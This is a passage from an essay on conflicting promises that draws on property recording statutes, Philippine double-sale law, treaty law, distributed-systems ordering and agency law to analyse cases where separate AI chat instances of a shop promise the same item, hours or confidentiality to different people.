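A strict first-in-time rule is hard on second buyers of land, who may have no way to discover the first sale. Kochan points out that without public records they would have to rely on the seller's word, and a dishonest seller has reason to hide the first sale. Every American state now has a recording statute, which lets buyers file their deeds in a public office and sometimes gives the land to the second buyer. An unfiled deed still transfers ownership from seller to buyer, but filing it protects the buyer against later buyers from the same seller.

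Under a *race* statute, the first buyer to record gets the land, even if they knew that someone else had already bought it. Only a few states, including North Carolina, have this rule. Under a *notice* statute, a later buyer who pays for the land without notice of the earlier sale gets it. Texas's *Property Code*, for example, makes an unrecorded sale void against such a buyer. Under a *race-notice* statute, the later buyer must both lack notice and record first. New York and Minnesota have this rule. *Minnesota Statutes 2018* protects a good-faith purchaser whose deed is "first duly recorded".

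Suppose an owner sells a plot of land on Monday and the buyer does not record the deed. On Tuesday, the owner sells the same plot to a second buyer, who pays the full price, does not know about the first sale, and records on Wednesday. Without a statute, the first buyer would keep the land. Under all three kinds of statute, the second buyer gets it. Under a race statute, they get it because they recorded first. A notice statute protects them from the moment they buy, because they did not know about the first sale. A race-notice statute requires both conditions, so they are not protected until they record on Wednesday.

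Small changes to the story make the statutes disagree. Each cell in this table names the buyer who gets the land.

| What happens | No statute | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's buyer has no notice and records on Wednesday | Monday's | Tuesday's | Tuesday's | Tuesday's |
| The same, but Tuesday's buyer knew of the first sale | Monday's | Tuesday's | Monday's | Monday's |
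| Tuesday's buyer has no notice, but Monday's buyer records first, early on Wednesday | Monday's | Monday's | Tuesday's | Monday's |
| Tuesday's buyer has no notice, and neither buyer ever records | Monday's | Monday's | Tuesday's | Monday's |

The last row relies on Kochan's point that the old first-in-time rule applies between buyers who never use the register. Notice states are the exception. There, a later buyer without notice wins "regardless of who records first, if ever", according to course notes from UTCLE, a provider of legal education in Texas.

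Monday's buyer could have avoided this by recording the deed on Monday. A recorded deed counts as notice to everyone, including people who never check the records. According to Kochan, Kansas courts also treat buyers as having notice if they knew facts that would have led a reasonably cautious person to discover the earlier sale. The notice rules protect only people who gave something of value, so someone who received the land as a gift on Tuesday would lose to Monday's buyer.

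Kochan treats these statutes as a second-best solution. Both buyers may be innocent and only one can have the land, so the outcome depends on what each could have done to protect themselves, by recording a deed or searching the records. He would still like the first buyer to win more often. He proposes a public website where buyers could post a claim as soon as they complete a purchase, before the official register is updated, so that later buyers would have a reason to ask questions.

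### Double sales in the Philippine Civil Code

The Philippines deals with double sales in one article of its Civil Code, Article 1544, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces with the rest of the code. For movable things, ownership goes to the buyer who first takes possession in good faith. For land and buildings, the article sets an order of preference:

1. the buyer who first registered the purchase in good faith;
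2. if nobody registered, the buyer who first took possession in good faith;
3. if nobody took possession either, the buyer with the oldest title, again provided there is good faith.

The date of the sale therefore matters only when nobody has registered or moved in. Good faith matters throughout, but the standard is much stricter for the second buyer. The Supreme Court of the Philippines (2004) explained in *Abrigo v. De Vera* that second buyers must remain ignorant of the first sale from the day they buy until they register or, failing that, take possession. A first buyer who learns of the second sale may still win by registering first. If Tuesday's buyer learned of Monday's sale on the way to the registry on Wednesday, registering would no longer help in the Philippines, but it would in an American race-notice state, where the buyer needs to be without notice only when taking the deed.

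In *Cruz v. Cabana*, a second buyer lost a property because he had registered his purchase in bad faith. According to Jur.ph's *Case Summary (G.R. No. 56232)*, Leodegaria Cabana sold the property to a married couple in October 1968 and to Abelardo Cruz five weeks later. Cruz registered his purchase in 1971, but he already knew about the couple's. The decision, as reproduced by Lawyerly, awarded the property to the couple, who had possessed it all along.

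In *Abrigo*, the later buyer won. Gloria Villafania sold a house in 1993, and her buyers sold it to the Abrigos in October 1997. A week later, Villafania sold the same house to Romana de Vera. Both sides registered their purchases. The land had a registered title, but the Abrigos and the people they bought from did not know this and used a separate register for land without one, so the court held that their registration did not count. De Vera had inspected Villafania's title and visited the house, where Villafania's relatives still lived, so she had bought in good faith and got the house.

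### What the losing buyer can still claim

In every system described so far, the priority rules settle the dispute between two buyers but not what the seller owes the one who loses. Recording statutes make this fairly explicit. Under the Texas code, an unrecorded sale that is void against a later buyer still binds the seller who made it. If Monday's buyer loses the land, Monday's sale was still real, and the seller has failed to honour it.

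Under the Philippine code, every seller implicitly promises to have the right to sell, and is liable to a buyer who later loses the thing in court to someone with an earlier right. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the seller must pay what the thing is worth when the buyer loses it. Someone who bought a machine for $950 would recover $980 if its value had risen to that amount, but only $850 if it had fallen to that. The seller also owes the costs of the lawsuit and, if the sale was in bad faith, further damages. Articles 1916 and 1917 also provide damages for the losing buyer when a principal and an agent have made incompatible contracts, as the law firm Alburo Law Offices (2022) explains.

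In *Abrigo*, Villafania still owed money to both sides after De Vera won the house. The courts ordered her to pay the losing couple 130,000 pesos in damages and legal fees, plus costs. The couple had bought from her buyers, so this was not compensation for breaking a contract with them. She also owed De Vera 430,000 pesos plus interest.

The losing buyer does not always have a claim against the seller. An American seller can use a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever the seller owns without promising that the seller owns anything. A buyer who accepts one may have no claim over an earlier sale, unless perhaps the seller lied. The closest equivalent in a shop is a condition such as "subject to availability", because a customer who accepts it has no outright promise of the unit.

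Under Hobbes's rule, the later promisee gets neither the thing promised nor a claim for a broken promise. These laws decide separately who gets the thing and whether the other promisee has a claim. They are mostly consistent with Owens's view that an obligation survives even when a conflicting one takes priority in performance. A recording statute may also reverse Hobbes's result by giving the land to the second buyer and leaving the first with a claim for money.

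### Treaties with different partners

A state can also make incompatible promises in treaties, which raise the same issue without involving a sale. Article 30 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* covers successive treaties on the same subject. If both treaties have the same parties, the later one prevails wherever the two are incompatible. This reverses the first-in-time rule, but it makes sense because the parties who made an agreement can jointly replace it.

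Suppose Ana opens two chats with the same shop, and one instance promises her delivery on Monday while another later promises Friday. She might invoke a rule that prefers the earlier claim. Normally the second agreement would replace the first, since people who agree to something new presumably mean to change what they agreed before. But the second instance didn't know about the Monday promise, so it could hardly have meant to change it.

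When a state makes conflicting treaties with different partners, Article 30 does not rank them. If state X has one treaty with Y and another with Z, the first governs what X and Y owe each other and the second governs what X and Z owe each other. The article also leaves open X's responsibility for making or applying a treaty that conflicts with what it owes another state. The International Law Commission drafted this rule, and its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains that all the normal consequences of a breach follow, so the injured state may end or suspend its treaty with X and may hold X responsible.

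The International Law Commission had considered a rule much closer to Hobbes's. In 1954, Hersch Lauterpacht, who was preparing the subject for the Commission, proposed that a treaty should be void if performing it would breach an earlier one. A partner that had not known of the earlier treaty might receive damages. Lauterpacht limited the proposal to serious conflicts and exempted treaties made in the general international interest. He also doubted that invalidity was usually the right concept, because a provision that gives way to one treaty may still be valid in relation to others. Some members of the Commission later favoured voiding only treaties whose parties all knew that they were infringing the rights of others under certain kinds of earlier treaty. The Commission decided to leave even those cases to the ordinary rules on responsibility, except where the earlier obligation was one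 that no treaty may override.

This protects both partners' claims but leaves open what X should do. In *Fragmentation of International Law*, Koskenniemi (2006) accepts, in a draft conclusion for a study group of the Commission, that a state with two incompatible treaties is bound to each partner separately and that no general rule determines which treaty it should perform. He recommends that the parties negotiate, and turn to dispute settlement if that fails. The commentary *Article 30. Application of successive treaties relating to the same subject matter* attributes the difficulty to the lack of a central legislator to order international rules. A shop or a software vendor has less excuse, since it can decide in advance how its own promises rank.

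### The last unit and the pool of hours

Case 1 involves one movable thing and one seller, so property rules should be at their best there. They still give different answers.

Under the principle that nobody can give what they don't have, Ana gets the unit if the promise to her already made her its owner. If the shop only promised to sell it to her, the shop still owned it two seconds later and could transfer it to Ben. Under Article 1544, the unit goes to whichever customer first takes possession without knowing about the other, so Ben gets it if he collects it while Ana waits for delivery. If neither has collected it, the article has no further rule for movable things. The code lets a buyer of specific goods ask a court to order delivery instead of damages, but if Ana and Ben both asked, the court could grant only one request.

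Article 1544 also has conditions, which the Philippine Supreme Court restated in 2025 in *Cesa v. Brucelas*. According to NDV Law's *What Is the Rule on Double Sale of Real Property?*, the sales must be valid and involve exactly the same property, and the buyers must have acquired their interests from the same seller. If two instances counted as separate sellers, the last condition would not be met. In Case 1, however, the shop is the seller because neither instance owns any stock.

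A race rule would favour the customer whose order reached the stock system first, even if the other instance had made its promise earlier. When deeds arrive simultaneously, North Carolina presumes that the one with the lowest document number has priority, or the one with the earliest book and page number if the deeds have no document numbers. The losing party may bring evidence against the presumption. A shop could use order numbers in the same way, without having to prove which instance made its promise first.

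A pure notice rule works badly here because Ben cannot see Ana's conversation. He would nearly always lack notice, so the later customer would nearly always win. The rule is tolerable for land because the first buyer can record the deed and put everyone else on notice. Ana has no equivalent way to give notice. Even if her instance entered the promise in the shop's ledger, only the shop's staff and its other instances would read it, so Ben would still lack notice. If the other instances never consulted the log, the entry would protect Ana about as little as registration in the wrong register protected the Abrigos.

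The tests of good faith and notice all concern what the buyers knew, so who gets the unit does not depend on whether either instance knew about the other's promise. The instances' ignorance might affect what the losing buyer can recover, because sellers in bad faith owe more. That raises the question of whether a shop acts in bad faith when its logs contain both promises but no single instance has seen both.

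Case 2 has no single thing to award, but mortgage law offers a model. If an owner borrows from two lenders against one house and then defaults, the lender with priority is repaid in full from the sale before the other gets anything. Under this rule, the consultancy's 100 hours would be split 40 to the first client, 40 to the second, and 20 to the third, who would also have a claim for the missing 20. Equal division, which Grotius's rule for creditors suggested, would give each client 33⅓ hours and a claim for the missing 6⅔. Priority is probably better if a job is useless until it is finished.

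### The resignation

Case 3 involves nothing that anyone could own. The employee wants silence and the employer wants a report, and neither is a thing the model could give to one person and then no longer have for the other. One could reply, following Grotius, that a promise to report gives away part of the model's liberty to stay silent. This reply relies again on the transfer view of promising, which sales law does not support, because sales law gives priority to people who have acquired things.

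Possession is also a poor test, because the employer would possess the news only once somebody had disclosed it and broken the promise of silence. A rule that favoured the first to take possession would therefore always favour disclosure. Registration fails for a similar reason, since an entry recording a promise to keep a particular employee's resignation secret would reveal the resignation to anyone entitled to read it. A court also cannot take news back from an employer the way it can take land from one buyer and give it to another.

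The promise to the employer is probably older, since it covers any departure the instance learns of and an employer could arrange it on the first day. If the older promise always won, every employer could defeat all later promises of confidentiality by asking early. The good-faith test fits this case better than the date rule. An employee who knew about the promise to report resembles Cruz, who registered a purchase while knowing of an earlier one. An employee with no reason to suspect it is more like De Vera.

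Article 30 is easier to apply here, because a treaty need not concern a piece of property. If an outside vendor operates both instances and is the promisor, it owes the employee silence and the employer a report, and it remains responsible to whichever one it fails. But this part of the article assumes that one state has made both treaties. If the instances are separate promisors, they resemble two states with one treaty each, so there is no conflict for the article to govern.

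Even where the vendor is responsible to both the employer and the employee, compensation may suit one much better than the other. If the vendor stays silent, the employer might lose two weeks in finding a replacement, a loss that can be valued in money. Money would be a less adequate remedy for the employee, who might lose the current job before securing the next one if the vendor reports.

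## When neither promise came first

A rule that favours the earlier promise works only if someone can tell which promise was earlier. Recording statutes make this easier for land by having buyers file their deeds with a public office. A shop whose instances promise stock in parallel has no central record like this unless it builds one, and without it, perhaps neither Ana's promise nor Ben's counts as earlier.

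### The happened-before relation

An airline might decide to grant any reservation that a customer requests before the flight is full. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, points out that "before" is hard to define when the requests reach separate computers. He therefore defines an order of events without using clocks. He treats a system as a set of processes that send each other messages, where each process is a sequence of events. An event $a$ *happened before* an event $b$, written $a \rightarrow b$, in three situations:

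1. Both events belong to the same process, and $a$ comes earlier in it.
2. $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$, so that $a \rightarrow c$ and $c \rightarrow b$ for some event $c$.

If neither $a \rightarrow b$ nor $b \rightarrow a$, the two events are concurrent. In other words, neither could have influenced the other.

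In Case 1, each instance is a process. Let $a$ be the promise to Ana and $b$ the promise to Ben. No chain of messages began after one promise and reached the other instance before it promised, so the promises are concurrent. This is true even if both instances first asked the stock system whether the unit was free. If Ana's instance had recorded its promise there, and Ben's instance had read the record before promising, a chain would have connected $a$ to $b$.

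Concurrent events can be far apart in time. In Case 3, the promise to the employer could be six months older than the promise to the employee, and the two would still be concurrent if no information passed from one conversation to the other. The dates would show which promise was older, but the instance that made the later one had no way to take the older one into account.

Which promise came first can also depend on whether a promise is made when the instance writes it, when the customer reads it, or when the customer accepts it. If a promise requires acceptance, as Darwall argues, the promise to Ben could be complete before the promise to Ana, even though Ana's instance wrote first.

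### What the clocks can prove

According to the logs, Ana's promise came two seconds before Ben's. Suppose that the two clocks may differ by up to three seconds. The true gap could then be anything from

$$2 - 3 = -1 \quad \text{to} \quad 2 + 3 = 5$$

seconds, where a negative number means that Ben's promise came first. The logs are therefore only weak evidence. If every clock difference within that range were equally likely, there would be a five in six chance that Ana's promise came first.

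A shop can do better than this with its own machines. Lamport takes a typical crystal-controlled clock to run fast or slow by at most about one part in a million. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions would take about 17 days to get three seconds apart. He also proves that machines can limit the difference by exchanging timestamped messages. The largest difference is approximately

$$\epsilon \approx d(2\kappa\tau + \xi)$$

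where $\kappa$ is the drift rate, $\tau$ is the longest wait between messages on any link, $\xi$ is the unpredictable part of a message's delay, and $d$ is the largest number of links that a message must cross between two machines. If two directly linked machines exchange messages every minute, with up to a tenth of a second of unpredictable delay, their clocks will stay within about a tenth of a second of each other. A two-second gap would then show that Ana's promise really was earlier.

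If better clocks showed that the promise to Ana came first, that would satisfy Hobbes, because in his view that promise left the shop with no right to give Ben, whether or not Ben's instance could have known about it. It would matter less to someone who favours the first promise on the grounds that later parties could have discovered it, because better clocks would not help Ben or his instance find out about Ana.

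### Orders made by algorithms

An algorithm can put every event into a single sequence even when some are concurrent. In Lamport's method, each process keeps a counter and raises it between events. Every message carries the sender's current count, and a process that receives a message moves its own counter past that number. If $a \rightarrow b$, then $a$ has the lower count. The system sorts events by count and breaks ties with an arbitrary ordering of the processes.

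Suppose Ana asked many questions, so her instance's counter stood at 40 when it made its promise, while Ben's stood at 12 when his instance made its own. The method would put Ben's promise first because his conversation was shorter, regardless of the order accurate clocks would have shown. If both counters had stood at 12, the customer whose instance was higher on the list would have won. Lamport mentions a "fairer" variant in which the tie-break changes with the count, so that one process does not win every tie.

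The sequence can contradict an order that the customers know about. Lamport's example is a person who makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a request there. The second request may get the lower timestamp because the computers have no record of the call. Likewise, Ana might phone Ben to say she has secured the last unit, and Ben might then open a chat and get a promise of the same unit with a lower timestamp. In one of Lamport's remedies, the first person tells the friend their request's timestamp so that the second request gets a later one. Ben would have little reason to cooperate, since Ana would then get the unit.

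An order of this kind has little moral weight in itself. A counter that reads 12 does not show that Ben acquired any right before Ana, and Lamport calls the order "somewhat arbitrary". It may still be useful as a procedure, because everyone who applies the rule gets the same answer and the shop cannot choose the customer who offered $950. But the shop would have to fix the rule before knowing who would benefit, and neither it nor the customers should be able to influence the result. They could influence it if the rule sorts by count and Ben can win by saying less, or if the rule uses a list of instances and the shop can send favoured customers to those near the top.

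Financial systems show how much people will do to influence an order. He, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems*, report that people have extracted more than $686 million on the Ethereum network by manipulating the order of transactions. One defence is to have many computers report the order in which they received transactions and then follow the majority. This can fail even if every computer is honest. Suppose that Cara also wants the unit and that three servers receive the requests in these orders:

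- Ana, Ben, Cara
- Ben, Cara, Ana
- Cara, Ana, Ben

Two of the three servers put Ana before Ben, two put Ben before Cara, and two put Cara before Ana. No single order matches all three majorities. Existing systems place such transactions in one batch, don't guarantee fairness within it, and apply a fixed tie-break such as the transactions' identifiers.

### Why a first-transaction rule needs a shared history

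Digital money has the same problem as the shop, because someone can try to send the same coin to two people. Nakamoto's rule in *Bitcoin* (2008) is that only the earliest transaction counts. The recipient therefore needs to know that the coin has not already been spent, and Nakamoto writes that the only way to confirm this is "to be aware of all transactions". A central mint that processed every payment would have a record of them all. Without one, the participants must announce transactions publicly and agree on the order in which they arrived.

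Bitcoin's participants build that history in blocks, each of which takes a lot of computation to produce. If two blocks appear at the same time, each participant works on the one they received first and keeps the other in case its branch grows longer. The next block normally breaks the tie, and everybody moves to the longer branch. If the competing blocks contain conflicting payments, the network treats the payment on the longer branch as the first, even if the payer sent the other one earlier.

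Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with 10% of the computing power has less than a 0.1% chance of reversing a payment once five more blocks follow it. At one block every ten minutes, that means waiting about 50 minutes. A shop that trusts its own stock system can act as the mint and avoid most of this wait.

*The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proves that if only one process can spend from each account, a system can prevent double spending without everyone agreeing on a single order of payments. That process decides the order of its own payments, and the others check that the account has enough money. If $k$ processes share an account, however, preventing overspending is as hard as getting those $k$ processes to agree on a single value.

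In their proof, $k$ processes share an account holding $2k$ coins, and process number $p$ tries to withdraw $2k - p$. With three processes, the account holds 6 coins and the attempted withdrawals are 5, 4 and 3. Any two would exceed 6, so only one can succeed, and the 1, 2 or 3 coins left over identify the winner. An account that reliably prevents overspending therefore also makes the processes agree on a winner. The last unit in Case 1 works in much the same way, so instances that can all promise it need some way to agree on who gets it. They wouldn't need to agree if the shop let only one instance promise that unit.

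The consultancy in Case 2 needs less coordination. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh, 2022) describes a protocol that lets simultaneous payments from a shared account proceed in parallel as long as the account can cover them all. Two promises of 40 hours could go ahead this way, but if a third would take the total past 100 hours, the instances might have to agree on which promises to make.

### Locks, reservations and two-phase commit

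The simplest way for the shop to prevent a double promise is a lock, which lets only one instance at a time use the unit's stock record. Ana's instance takes the lock, sees that the unit is free, marks it as hers, makes the promise, and releases the lock. Ben's instance has to wait. When it gets the lock, it sees that the unit is taken and can offer Ben something else.

Ben's wait depends on how long Ana's instance holds the lock. Databases usually hold locks for milliseconds, but an instance may hold one for minutes. The two instances can also deadlock if both take a shared lock to read the record and then ask for an exclusive lock to change it, because each is waiting for the other to release its shared lock. The system then has to cancel one of them and make it start again.

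In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these drawbacks with pairs of AI agents doing office work and repairing computer services. They designed ten pairs of tasks to clash and ran each pair ten times under each method. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. With locks, far more runs ended correctly, but there were 0.81 deadlocks per run and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they ran one after the other. Letting both agents work freely and restarting one after a conflict was slower than running them in turn. Since every pair was designed to clash, these drawbacks would probably be smaller in a shop where most customers want different things.

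Lyu and colleagues' own method notifies an agent when another has changed something it relied on, so that it can repair its plan. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, but gave about 5% fewer correct results. The method cannot repair irreversible actions, such as emailing an outsider, so an agent must wait to take them until every agent ahead of it in a preset order has finished. The shop cannot undo a promise by itself either, because it can delete its record of the promise to Ana, but only Ana can release the shop from it. *Atomix* (2026) describes a similar system that holds back irreversible actions until it is safe to release them. In a test, it blocked all 500 messages that the AI agents should not send and released all 500 valid ones. A shop could likewise hold back the sentence "it's yours" until the stock system had confirmed the sale.

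A reservation lets the shop avoid holding a lock through a whole conversation. *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) describes how ticket sellers mark each seat as available, purchase pending, or purchased. In Case 1, Ana's instance would briefly lock the record, change the unit to "purchase pending" in her name, and tell her she has ten minutes to buy. Ben's instance would see that somebody had a hold on the unit and could put him on a waiting list. The unit would become "purchased" if Ana paid, or "available" again if her time ran out.

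Here Ben has to wait, and he may lose ten minutes to a customer who never buys. Helland and Campbell also warn that dishonest buyers can hold the best seats, try to resell them at a profit, and release the rest without paying. A shorter hold limits this but gives honest customers less time to decide.

Sometimes several systems must agree before the shop can make a promise. *Two-phase commit* ensures that they either all go ahead or all stop. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set out the steps, which would work as follows for Ana's purchase if her instance, the stock system and the payment system all had to agree:

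1. Ana's instance tells a coordinator that it is prepared to sell.
2. The coordinator asks the stock system and the payment system to prepare.
3. The stock system sets the unit aside, the payment system authorises $900, and both report that they are prepared.
4. The coordinator tells all three to commit, and only then does Ana's instance make the promise.

If Ben's instance starts the same process while the unit is set aside for Ana, the stock system rejects the prepare request, and the coordinator cancels Ben's sale before anyone promises him the unit. This protection depends on that rejection, so two-phase commit still needs something like a lock on the unit.

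With $N$ participants, a successful sale takes $3N - 1$ messages, which is eight here, and the participants wait through four consecutive message delays. A more serious delay occurs if the coordinator fails after every participant has reported being prepared. The participants cannot tell whether it decided to commit or cancel, so they must wait until somebody repairs it, and neither Ana nor Ben can have the unit in the meantime. Gray and Lamport's alternative uses $2F + 1$ coordinators and keeps working as long as $F + 1$ of them do, so a shop with three coordinators could lose one without stopping sales.

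### When the network is split

All these methods require an instance to reach the shared record. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proves that a system cannot guarantee both *consistency* and *availability* if the network may lose any number of messages. Consistency means the system behaves like a single machine handling one request at a time. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.

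In the proof, a network is split into two halves with no messages passing between them. A user changes a stored value in one half, and availability requires the system to complete the change. Another user then reads the value in the other half, and availability requires an answer there too. But that half has not received the change, so it returns the old value, which is inconsistent.

Similar reasoning applies to the last unit. Suppose Ana's instance can't communicate with Ben's, and each must give an outright yes or no. Neither instance can rule out that its customer is the only one asking. If the shop wants to sell the unit whenever just one person asks, both instances must say yes, and the shop has promised the unit twice.

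During a split, the shop can let only the side that holds the stock record make promises, which protects consistency but turns away customers on the other side. Or it can let both sides make promises and apologise later if it can't keep every promise. Helland and Campbell think the choice should depend on the goods. A seller can promise a Harry Potter book based on a local guess about stock, but a one-of-a-kind Gutenberg Bible needs strict coordination. They add that even perfect coordination would not eliminate apologies, because a forklift may run over the only copy in the warehouse.

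The consultancy could instead divide its hours among the instances in advance, so that none could promise another's hours. This would prevent overpromising but may waste capacity. With three instances, each would control 33⅓ hours, so none could promise a client 40.

Gilbert and Lynch also show that timers help. If an instance knows how long a reply should take, it can conclude that a message has been lost once that time has passed. It could then offer the unit on condition that the stock system confirms it is available. The theorem allows this because an instance can make a conditional promise without knowing whether the unit is still available.

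### Settling a true tie

Suppose the shop has made both promises anyway, and no evidence shows which came first. The shop could first offer Ana and Ben money to give up their claims. *Ensuring Trust in One Time Exchanges* describes how airlines auction off such payments until enough passengers give up their reservations. It notes that the auctions are often expensive and that some people may try to profit from them. But if Ana accepts $30 to wait for the next delivery, she releases the shop from its promise and it breaks no promise, whereas all the other methods leave somebody with a promise that the shop has not kept.

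If neither will accept a reasonable sum, the shop could deliver to the customer with the greater need, as Riedener and Schwind's account of promises suggests. It should rely on what Ana and Ben said before the dispute, since both have a reason to exaggerate once they know that need will decide it. Often what they said will not clearly differ, or the shop will know too little to compare their needs.

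Drawing lots gives Ana and Ben an equal chance and does not reward a faster connection or a shorter conversation. A tie-break by order number does the same if the shop assigns the numbers at random and nobody can choose or change them. Ana may still worry that the shop would rig the draw to get Ben's higher price. Fully compensating whoever loses the draw removes that motive. If a replacement costs $980, a shop that delivers to Ana receives $900 and owes Ben $30, leaving $870. If it delivers to Ben, it receives $950 and owes Ana $80, which also leaves $870.

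When a company cannot pay its debts, its unsecured creditors generally share what is left in proportion to what it owes them, whatever the dates of the debts. If client $i$ has a claim to $c_i$ hours and there are $H$ hours available, the client's share is

$$h_i = H \times \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

In Case 2, each client would get $100 \times 40/120 = 33\tfrac{1}{3}$ hours. If the promises had been for 60, 40 and 20 hours, the shares would be 50, 33⅓ and 16⅔, so each client would get five-sixths of what the consultancy had promised. This method treats the clients alike without relying on the order of the promises, but it cannot settle Case 1, because half a unit is no use to Ana or Ben.

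Division is not always the best choice even when it is possible. The consultancy could draw lots to decide which two clients get their full 40 hours and which one gets the remaining 20. Before the draw, each client can expect an average of

$$\frac{40 + 40 + 20}{3} = 33\tfrac{1}{3}$$

hours, exactly as under division. But if a job is worthless until all 40 hours are done, the draw is better for the same reason that priority was: it completes two jobs, while division completes none. If every hour of work is useful by itself, as with tutoring, division gives each client that average without the risk of ending up with only 20 hours.

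## Agency law on inconsistent contracts made by several agents

Every method so far for choosing between Ana and Ben assumes that the shop made both promises. The shop might deny this by arguing that Ben's instance lost the power to sell the unit as soon as Ana's instance had promised it to her, so Ben never had a contract with the shop. Landowners have made a similar argument about their human agents. Courts decide such disputes under agency law, the rules on when one person's words create obligations for another.

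### How an agent binds a principal

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the modern American rules. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its Restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Agency begins when a principal and a legal agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

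An agent can bind the principal in two main ways. An agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, they reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants them to act in this way. An agent has *apparent authority* if the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did.

An agent can have the power to bind a principal without having the right to do so. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of an art collector who writes to an auction house that a broker will be bidding for the collector. The broker has often bid more than $50,000, but this time the collector privately sets a limit of $25,000 per item. If the broker buys a painting for $40,000, the collector has to pay, because the auction house didn't know about the limit. The broker is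 then liable to the collector for exceeding it.

A principal can be bound without having said anything to the customer. By putting a clerk at the counter, a dry cleaner suggests that the clerk may do what counter clerks usually do. If the clerk promises a suit by tomorrow, Kleinberger thinks the business probably has to honour the promise, even if the owner had forbidden next-day promises. The agent's own claims are normally not enough to bind the principal. If a swindler sells burial insurance with home-made brochures, the customer has no claim against the company the swindler pretends to represent, because the company did nothing to suggest that the swindler worked for it.

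Secret instructions generally don't protect a principal. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen 2004) describes a principal who told an agent to pay 30 cents a pound on average for cotton and not to take ownership until it reached Memphis. In 1863 the agent bought 144 bales at 40 cents a pound, and fire destroyed 90 of them before anyone could load them onto a boat. The US Supreme Court made the principal pay because it was impractical for the seller to ask what the agent's instructions were.

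Customers can't see the opening instructions a shop gives its instances either. If the shop tells its instances never to promise the last unit and one promises it anyway, the customer can make the same argument as the cotton seller.

Kleinberger explains that courts examine each claim separately and look at the agent's power at the moment of the deal. Ana's and Ben's claims therefore each depend on whether the instance that made the promise could bind the shop at that time. Both instances could have had that power, so agency law can leave a principal bound by two contracts when it can perform only one.

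### One piece of land and two agents

In *Ahern v. Baker*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in July 1885, a landowner separately authorised two agents, Wheeler and Fairchild, to sell the same piece of land and sign the contract. This was roughly what a shop does when it runs two instances. He authorised both on 9 September 1884. Wheeler sold the land that day, and a deed completed the sale. On 10 September, Fairchild, who did not know about the sale, contracted to sell the land to somebody else. The owner refused to perform, and the second buyer sued him for damages.

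The court decided for the owner. It treated Fairchild's power as a special agency, one limited to a single named transaction. Such a power can end without notice to the agent, for example if the principal dies, the property no longer exists, or the principal has already sold it. The court held that the owner was free to employ several agents, and that a sale by one ended the others' power without notice unless their contracts with the owner required it. Anyone who dealt with Fairchild therefore took the risk that his power had already ended. The court also found no conduct by the owner that would estop (bar) him from relying on this argument.

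The second buyer got neither the land nor any money. This outcome is harsher than under the sales laws discussed earlier, which usually leave the losing buyer with a claim against the seller. Those laws apply to a seller who has made both sales, but in *Ahern* the owner was not liable because, in the court's view, Fairchild no longer had the power to make the second contract for him. The result is close to Hobbes's rule that an earlier covenant makes a later one void, although the court reached it without any theory of promising.

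Seven years later, in *Hill v. Jebb*, the Arkansas Supreme Court cited the Minnesota decision in a dispute between an owner and his broker. Jebb had written to Hill in February 1887, authorising him to sell some lots in Hot Springs for $30,000 at a commission of 2%. Jebb warned in the letter that the land was "subject to sale at any time to others". On 24 March, a man named Gaines telegraphed Jebb to accept a price of $26,000. Hill claimed his $600 commission, saying that he had sold the lots to two other buyers for the full $30,000 on the morning of 25 March, the day Jebb telegraphed Gaines to confirm.

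The court ruled against Hill, holding that the agency had only one purpose, which any sale would accomplish, whoever made it. Hill's lawyers had argued that Jebb should have told him the land was no longer for sale. The court replied that Hill had accepted a job that could end at any moment, so any hardship came from terms he had agreed to. Jebb would have been $3,400 better off selling to Hill's buyers, even after paying the commission.

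The reasoning applies better to Hill than to the buyer in Minnesota. Jebb had warned Hill in writing, and Hill could have asked for better terms. The Minnesota opinion does not mention anyone warning the second buyer that another agent was selling the same land. The Arkansas court also did not have to decide what Hill's disappointed buyers could claim from Jebb.

### When authority ends and nobody knows

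An owner would find the *Ahern* argument much harder to win under the American Law Institute's modern rules. Under section 3.09, changed circumstances end an agent's actual authority when the agent should reasonably conclude from them that the principal would no longer agree to the act. Under section 3.10, a principal's revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Fairchild had no such notice, and on 10 September he apparently still had good reason to think that the owner wanted the land sold. He therefore probably still had actual authority, and the second buyer would have had a claim for damages.

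An owner can avoid this by agreeing with each agent that any sale will end the agent's authority, as Jebb's letter effectively did. Under section 3.11, however, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. A second buyer may therefore succeed even though the agent no longer had the right to sell.

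Apparent authority can't last unless it first existed, though, and to show that it did, the buyer must point to something that came from the owner. The opinion in *Ahern* mentions no contact between the owner and the second buyer. Kleinberger describes one way an agent can fill this gap. Suppose a company's purchasing agent correctly tells a rancher that she may pay up to $2,500 per horse. The company later lowers her limit to $1,700, and the agent then agrees to pay $2,200. The rancher should be able to hold the company to the deal, because the agent had the company's permission to describe her authority and her description was accurate at the time. If Fairchild had told the second buyer about his power before Wheeler's sale, the buyer could make the same argument.

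Rasmusen gives two illustrations from the previous Restatement. In one, a principal dismisses a selling agent without telling customers. Customers who knew about the job or saw the principal's letter of appointment can enforce a later contract, but those who relied only on the agent's word cannot. In the other, a principal sends an agent to buy one sheep and tells a farmer that the agent may come by. The agent buys a sheep elsewhere and then another from the farmer. The first purchase ends his authority, as the first deal did in Minnesota, but here the principal must honour the second because he had told the farmer about the agent.

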